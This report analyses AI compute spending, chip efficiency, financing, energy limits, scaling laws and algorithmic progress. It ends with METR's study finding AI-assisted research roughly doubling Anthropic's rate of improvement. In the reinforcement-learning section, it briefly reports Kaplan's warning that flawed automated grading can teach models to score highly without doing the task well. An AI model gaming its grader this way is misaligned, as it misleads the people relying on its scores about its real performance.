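This growth comes from higher spending and better chips. Epoch AI calculates that capital expenditure by the five largest US spenders (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) grew about 70% a year between spring 2023 and early 2026. The performance that a dollar of chip spending buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.53, almost exactly the growth in new compute. The match is partly luck, because the five firms also spend on buildings and on things unrelated to AI. But it suggests that rising budgets, the part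 of the growth that can stop, have contributed somewhat more than half of it.

The leading developers have grown faster than the industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. They can outgrow the industry because they started with a modest share of its compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

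That headroom is temporary. In the newsletter's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a 20% share of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry, and fourfold growth would require the world's AI investment to more than double every year. A forecaster who extends the leading developers' recent growth to 2035 assumes that investment will grow that fast.

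Inference capacity for AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips rose 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which raw compute figures leave out. Demand still seems to have grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold.

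The gap is uncertain because Google's token counts mix small models with large ones and Epoch's estimate of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Prices and service problems are firmer evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and in April paying Anthropic customers faced usage limits and outages. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, a shortage means higher prices for the best models, even if those models keep improving.

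### Electricity and local opposition

AI systems draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak demand. If the trend continues, American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). All of US industry drew an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. In a 2024 study, Epoch expected the United States to have room for about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, so the industry is now planning for far more than utilities' forecasts allowed for at the time.

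The main obstacle is the wait for a grid connection rather than cost, since electricity is cheap next to the chips it runs. Developers increasingly avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way. But the IEA's satellite tracking, reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, shows many on-site gas projects still at an early stage, and the rapid swings in an AI data centre's demand are hard for generators to follow.

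A partial alternative is to use the existing grid better. If data centres partly shut down when other demand peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the US grid could accommodate another 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already do this if it were easy. Power shortages will therefore probably slow some projects without stopping overall growth before 2030.

Local politics may be a harder problem than engineering. Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) stresses that this demand is unevenly distributed. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in neighbourhoods near xAI's first Colossus site after the company installed gas turbines. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election where many candidates campaigned against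 data centres.

The evidence is mixed on voters' most common complaint, that data centres raise electricity bills. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less in states with many data centres than in the country as a whole, because new demand can spread a grid's fixed costs over more customers. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts, and point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which has also attracted many data centres.

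Local opposition is more likely to delay or relocate data centres than to prevent them. Some construction is already going abroad. According to Epoch's list, OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates will reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than the largest site anywhere has today. A middle power with spare electricity and quick permits could benefit from opposition in the United States. National limits on construction would be much more serious, because they would further restrict a part of the buildout that is already slow.

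### Who is paying

The five largest spenders' capital expenditure was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, it equalled 2.3% of US GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025. Understanding AI (2026), the newsletter that published these figures, finds no twentieth-century precedent for US infrastructure investment on this scale and thinks only the railway boom after the Civil War may compare.

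The 2.3% is an imperfect measure of American AI investment because it includes projects abroad and leaves out every other company. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* directly estimates US investment in data centres, computer hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share.

Extending the trend has recently predicted spending better than analysts have. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports first-quarter spending of $156.1 billion, close to Epoch's projection of $155.1 billion. Growth of 70% a year from there would give about $204 billion for the third quarter, and spending has since run ahead of that trend, unless the two sources count it differently. Wall Street's forecast for all of 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to the technology news site TNW (2026).

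Until recently these companies could pay for this spending with the cash their businesses generated, but that cash has grown only about 23% a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, a first for Google in its 22 years as a public company. Google and Meta both reached that point sooner than Epoch's June trend lines projected, which was early 2027 for Google and late 2027 for Meta. Microsoft still has cash left over. FactSet (2026) describes a general shift to borrowing, share sales and leasing, and Understanding AI reports that AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle have sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares in 2026.

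Anthropic shows how a young company can finance far more than it earns. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that others then took on for the project. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and the chips are the collateral.

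Lenders accept this partly because Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last, pays 8.5%. Google gives similar support to five data centres that raised another $15.2 billion.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but The Information's account of a panel of cloud-company executives names capital as the main bottleneck. Both may be right about different borrowers. The executives came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are much smaller than Google or Amazon. Anthropic, by contrast, had two rich suppliers willing to share its risk through guarantees. Those guarantees also tie the companies together, so a default by Anthropic would cost Broadcom money just when its chip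 sales were falling.

### The bubble argument and the reply

S&P Global (2026) describes a common pattern in investment booms. Companies keep investing until the return on the next project no longer covers its financing cost, and then investment falls for a period. The worry is that AI companies are close to that point and depend on outside investors who may lose patience.

There are reasons to take it seriously. Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, expects model makers to become low-margin suppliers of a commodity, and notes that this year's capacity shortage came mostly from one use, software development. OpenAI has cut prices on two recent models after business customers moved work to cheaper Chinese ones, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI's loss also grew faster than its revenue in the quarter that article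 covers, and it raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion it had hoped for in its latest funding round. The share of American businesses paying for AI may be levelling off too. Among 85,000 customers of the payments company Ramp, the share paying Anthropic has barely risen since July, and the share paying OpenAI has been flat since mid-2025.

The main reply is that revenue has grown faster than investment. Understanding AI cites an estimate that the industry's AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year to an annual rate of more than $40 billion. Existing customers are also spending much more. Those who bought from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

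The five firms invested at an annual rate of $920 billion in the third quarter, 2.7 times the industry's revenue. If revenue kept growing 4.2-fold a year and investment 2.2-fold, revenue would overtake investment in about 18 months. Revenue growth that fast would be hard to sustain, and some of the revenue would go to running the models. But if investment levels off, investors can recover their money with much slower revenue growth. By one estimate, Anthropic's revenue has to grow only about 2% a month through 2030 to cover its costs. Between May and October, its annualized revenue grew from about $47 billion to $81 billion, or roughly 11% a month, even though growth had slowed.

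A fall in AI companies' share prices could slow the build-out, because companies that finance it by selling shares would get less for each one. It would not by itself show that demand for AI had weakened. The build-out also depends on willing lenders, so a forecaster should watch interest rates on unguaranteed debt, such as the 8.5% in Anthropic's deal, as well as share prices. A crash would hurt shareholders more than capability, because the chips would keep running under new owners, probably at lower rents.

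### Why spending growth has to slow

Suppose the five firms' spending starts at 2.3% of US GDP and doubles every year, slightly slower than it grew over the past year. If GDP stayed constant, spending would reach 4.6% of GDP after one year, 9.2% after two and 18.4% after three, which is about as much as all US private investment today. It would reach 74% after five years and exceed the whole economy a few months later.

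Changing the assumptions moves the date only a little. If nominal GDP grows 5% a year, spending still reaches about 16% of GDP after three years. At the 70% growth rate of 2023 to 2026, spending takes almost four years, instead of three, to pass 18%. Spending outside the United States and contributions from foreign investors might push the date back another year or two.

Spending growth must therefore slow well before 2035 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, which would raise the ceiling on spending. A planner who expects that should state it as a separate assumption, because a forecast of fast compute growth would depend on it.

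Analysts already expect the slowdown. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Forecasts for this year were much too low, so the timing is not very reliable. Still, a plateau of some kind is a better default assumption for the 2030s than continued doubling.

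### What flat spending would buy

Even if spending stayed flat, the amount of compute bought each year would grow, because the same money would buy better chips. Epoch AI divided the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter by their price, adjusted for inflation, and found that the result rose 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as much compute every 21 months. The table compares the new compute bought each year with the amount bought in 2026.

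| Annual spending | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as now (compute up 2.5-fold a year) | 2.5 times | 16 times | about 1,500 times |
| Stays flat | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 24 times |
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 0.75 times | 1.7 times | 12 times |

In eight years, near the end of Leicht's decade, flat spending would still buy 24 times as much compute a year as in 2026, but only about a sixtieth of what the present trend implies. If spending halved permanently, compute would reach any given level a further 21 months later. So for a ten-year forecast, a crash matters less than whether spending ever returns to rapid growth.

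The total stock of chips would grow faster than these purchases at first. If no chips wore out, a company that had been increasing its purchases 2.5-fold a year and then froze its budget would still expand its stock by about 90% in the following year and 70% in the year after. A plateau in spending would therefore take a few years to have its full effect on AI developers.

The analysts' forecast falls between the first two rows. Spending in 2030 would be about 1.5 times that of 2026, and each dollar would buy nearly five times as much computing power, so companies would buy about 7.6 times as much new compute. That is average growth of 66% a year, compared with 150% a year if the present trend continued, which would bring the 2030 total to 39 times that of 2026.

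The 49% is the least certain number in this calculation. With Epoch's range of 36% to 66%, the 24-fold increase could be anywhere from 12-fold to 58-fold. Improvement has also been uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The figures use chips' theoretical speed, which real workloads rarely reach. Memory has risen from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components since early 2024, so a continued memory shortage would slow the gains. But a slump in orders could force Nvidia to accept lower margins, and each dollar would then buy more computing power.

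## Convert inputs into capability

Spending and chips determine how much compute developers have, but a forecast must also estimate what models can do with it. Forecasters use formulas that relate compute to a model's error, and estimates of how much more developers get out of the same compute each year. These methods account for past progress fairly well, but are much less reliable for predicting which abilities will appear, or when.

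### The scaling law

In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is high when it gave little probability to the token that actually came next. The usual scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nothing can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, so increasing only one of them soon stops helping.

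Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. If a developer divides a compute budget C between model size and data in the best way, the law simplifies to

L − E = K/C^c, where c = ab/(a + b)

and K is another constant. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured c at 0.093, and cite a value of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who used different text. At 0.154, ten times as much compute removes 30% of the error above E. At 0.093 it removes 19%.

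Suppose error starts at 1.00. With the higher value of c, three successive tenfold increases in compute reduce it to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.35. The third reduction is about half the size of the first and requires a hundred times as much additional compute.

### Why the error does not predict abilities

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test data, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Nobody could have inferred from the increase from 40% to 47% that the model would start solving open problems. OpenAI expects more new abilities at losses between 0.68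 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

The company does not know E for its test data either. As the models' loss approaches that floor, it will fall more slowly, even if their abilities keep growing as fast as before.

Smaller falls in the loss need not mean smaller gains in capability, at least on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared models that shared the same training recipe but differed in size. Each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount to the capability score, roughly 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But the result comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each.

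### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute, through better model designs, training methods and data. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it triples the effective compute it gets from the same hardware.

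One way to estimate the gain is to choose a capability level and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. Another is to fit a statistical model, as Ho and colleagues did. They found that when the training recipe stays the same, the capability score rises by 0.168 points on their scale for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They also found that the scores of frontier models rose by 0.297 points a year more than their compute explained. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year.

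Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives an estimate at the low end, based on small models trained with the methods and data of successive years.

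| Source | Yearly efficiency gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | – |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | – |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A commenter on the forum version of MIRI's essay, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objects that the result comes mostly from a few models, such as Grok 3, whose training was so inefficient that later developers could match them with much less compute. MIRI's figure may still be useful to a country estimating how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, but it overstates how fast the frontier advances.

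The rest comes from poor data. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and most estimates barely cover post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Many forecasts still use an older study's central estimate of a threefold gain. That is a cautious assumption, and a tenfold gain is also defensible.

### Whether small-scale gains carry over

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. At small scale, all the improvements they considered gave a combined gain of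 less than 100-fold.

Two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale. Much of the efficiency gain may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as compute grows, rather than from a steady flow of new ones, and it would shrink if compute stopped growing. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used an earlier version of these results in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. It estimated that efficiency doubled every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

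The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and the LSTM results cover compute budgets about 100,000 times smaller than those of 2023. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than old ideas working better at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so compute grows too little between measurements to distort their estimates much.

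Forethought cites research showing the opposite problem, in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but did harm at large ones. So a national laboratory with a hundredth of the leaders' compute cannot assume that the leaders' methods will work equally well for it, or that its own discoveries will work for the leaders.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, much of the progress has come after pre-training, mainly from reinforcement learning. This method works only if the model can already solve some of its practice problems and if grading its answers is cheap and reliable. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that language models improved enough to solve some of the problems. Grading was practical in mathematics and programming because automatic checks cost very little, even when run millions of times.

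The training also taught models to use long chains of reasoning well. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with its predecessor. Reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from reasoning that was roughly 30 times as long.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on that article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses of 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5, a larger model without this extra training, had a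 lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. Compared with GPT-4o, more pre-training thus added 10 points, while reinforcement learning with longer reasoning added 22.

Treatment plans and diplomatic briefs have no answer key. Experts can grade them, but slowly, and they often disagree. Another AI model can grade them cheaply, but training then rewards whatever that model rates highly. Kaplan warns that flawed grading can teach a model to get high scores without doing the task well. Skills learned in mathematics and programming may carry over to such work, but Forethought knows of no accepted way to measure how much they do.

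### The argument that scaling will stop paying

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how its disappointing release in February 2025 seemed to confirm the previous autumn's headlines that scaling was dead. Reinforcement learning was simply a much cheaper way to improve a model at the time. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built its flagship models on the same base model for 18 months.

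Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning cannot stay this cheap. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two costs were equal for its Grok 4 in July 2025.

The returns to reinforcement learning also looked poor. OpenAI's charts showed scores on a mathematics competition rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute. Ord calculates that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. By his rough estimate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much, which no company could afford. In November 2025 he expected at most one or two more cheap jumps in capability. After that,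 he expected progress to depend on longer reasoning, which users would pay for with every query.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord drew these slopes from a few points on charts with most of the numbers removed, and that methods have improved since. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) partly supports both sides. It found that results follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, as Ord's argument would suggest. But on comparable tests, its improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one.

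Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, another model needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. A country that buys AI can therefore expect a new ability to be expensive at first and much cheaper within two years. However, small models that imitate larger ones tend to be less robust than their test scores suggest.

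METR's November figures show no sign of the slowdown Ord expected. One likely reason is that pre-training began to improve again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and the test data are limited.

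Scaling inference may also bring more gains than Ord assumed. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Running many agents at once looks less promising. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that the benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly as the number of agents grows.

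Ord may well be right that each method becomes too expensive to scale. That would cause a general slowdown only if developers found nothing else to scale, and so far they have found new methods. A forecaster should expect periods of slower progress between methods, but has little basis for predicting when they will happen.

### The supply of text

If model size and data grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, data has to grow with the square root of compute. Fivefold yearly growth in compute would then require 2.2 times as much text each year, or 56 times as much after five years, which is much faster than people write new text.

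Better data selection has helped so far. In Patel and Han's experiments, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, while improvements in the models reduced it 3.7-fold. But most of the later datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, and that selection can be improved only a limited number of times. The advantage may also be smaller for large models, which can make use of mediocre text.

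Estimates of when training text will run out are poor. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post about Millidge's essay, suggests 2028 to 2031 but doesn't measure the supply. Repeating the same text in training helps only up to a point. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) reports that using it more than about twice particularly harms mixture-of-experts models, a common design that uses only part of the network for each token.

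Synthetic data, which AI models generate, is the main substitute. It clearly helps developers who are behind. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But it learned from that larger model, and Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper to reach without giving access to a higher one.

Frontier developers need a way to tell good synthetic data from bad. In mathematics and programming, a computer can discard wrong answers. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can be added to a general collection of text without making models worse, which they call a crucial question. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data limits will slow progress but not stop it. That seems reasonable for work a computer can check, but a shortage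 of human examples could matter much more in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

### Ten years of effective compute

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, and efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3). Halving a growth rate here means doubling the doubling time, so fivefold annual growth becomes 2.2-fold (√5) and threefold becomes 1.7-fold (√3).

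The last column of the table assumes that capability scores keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Assumption | Effective compute, yearly growth | Increase after ten years | Capability gain, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 15-fold | 580 billion times | 100% |
| Compute growth halves | 6.7-fold | 180 million times | 70% |
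| Algorithmic progress halves | 8.7-fold | 2.4 billion times | 80% |
| Compute growth halves and slows algorithmic progress | 5.2-fold | 15 million times | 61% |

The last row uses Forethought's doubling times of 7 and 13 months, which imply that almost half of algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. If compute grew half as fast, the yearly efficiency gain would then fall from threefold to about 2.3-fold.

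Halving the growth of compute cuts effective compute after ten years by a factor of about 3,000, but reduces the capability gain by only 30%. On the Epoch index, the gain over the decade would be about 98 points, compared with 140 on the present trend. A plateau in investment would slow progress a great deal but not end it. If spending on chips stayed flat from the start and training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the gain would still be roughly 77 points, or about 55% of the trend.

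Whether a slowdown in algorithmic progress or in compute growth matters more depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, which is the least certain input. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, halving algorithmic progress leaves 71% of the capability gain, while halving compute growth leaves 79%. The two slowdowns matter equally when efficiency and compute grow at the same rate.

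The fivefold figure may also be too high for recent models. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, so fivefold growth a year would have brought the largest training runs to almost 4 × 10^27 by mid-2026. Unless Anthropic's largest models are exceptions, recent progress has depended more on efficiency than the first row assumes. Most of those models would also fall below Schwab and colleagues' threshold for a frontier model.

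The capability column is the weakest part of the calculation, because it extends a relationship from a dozen LLaMA models across as many as 12 further orders of magnitude. The table also leaves out any effect of AI systems speeding up research.

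## Allow for AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts of effective compute usually assume that algorithms improve by the same factor every year. That assumption fails if AI systems do a growing share of the research, because each better model helps developers build the next one sooner. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded in November 2026 that this has begun at the company, and that its models now improve about twice as fast as before. It is much less clear whether the acceleration will build on itself, and the answer affects a ten-year forecast more than that of any other question.

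### When the feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback as a loop. People and AI systems find better algorithms, better algorithms turn the same training compute into a more capable model, and that model does more of the research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but some writers apply the term to any feedback and others only to research without humans. Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether capabilities would keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration.

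The simplest case is a company where AI does all the research. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. The outcome depends on whether each doubling of research effort still yields at least a doubling of software efficiency.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement at any given level of technology. If a doubling of effort yields two doublings of efficiency, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If it yields exactly one, every doubling takes 12 months. If it yields only half a doubling, the next two take 24 and 48 months, and the feedback fades.

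Cunningham and colleagues estimate this return from past growth:

return to research = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of effort)

They take both factors to be about three, which gives a return of 1, on the boundary. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly efficiency gain, the return would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. Faster growth in research effort would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

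People still do much of the research, so better software raises total research effort by less than in the simple case. The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore multiplies the return by two more numbers: the capability gained from better algorithms and the research effort gained from a more capable model. On the Epoch index, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, each point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, or 60% of what is needed.

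That result is fragile. If the return is 2.1, the required figure falls to about 7%, and the condition already holds. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the 9% has been rising. Two of them call the calibration very loose in a companion note, METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Scarce compute for experiments

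Researchers need chips to test ideas for better algorithms. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI produces many more ideas but researchers have no more chips, the extra ideas may just wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace experiments, for instance by choosing tests more carefully or catching mistakes before a run starts. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two inputs are useful only together. The table shows how much total research effort rises if labour grows but experiment compute doesn't, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

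| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

In the first row, even unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort, which would stop any runaway acceleration. In the last row, a shortage of compute would barely slow it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which row is closest to the truth, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the findings inconclusive in its paper.

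The compute available for experiments also keeps growing. Better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, although data centres take about two years to build. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. That helps less if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, and developers have not published the data needed to tell whether they do.

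AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency almost doubles, but the other step then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which stall until AI can help with the remaining step. So an acceleration that meets the condition today may stop meeting it later.

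### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study is the most direct evidence of how strong the feedback is now. Infobae reports that METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings a week later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the material it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

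The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation includes three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure near two, according to 80,000 Hours.

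METR also based its overall judgement on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with wide uncertainty. The timing fits this explanation, since progress sped up around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

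Most of this help comes from AI working as an assistant. METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. By Anthropic's count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

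METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can check only part of the study. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that METR's team still disagrees about it.

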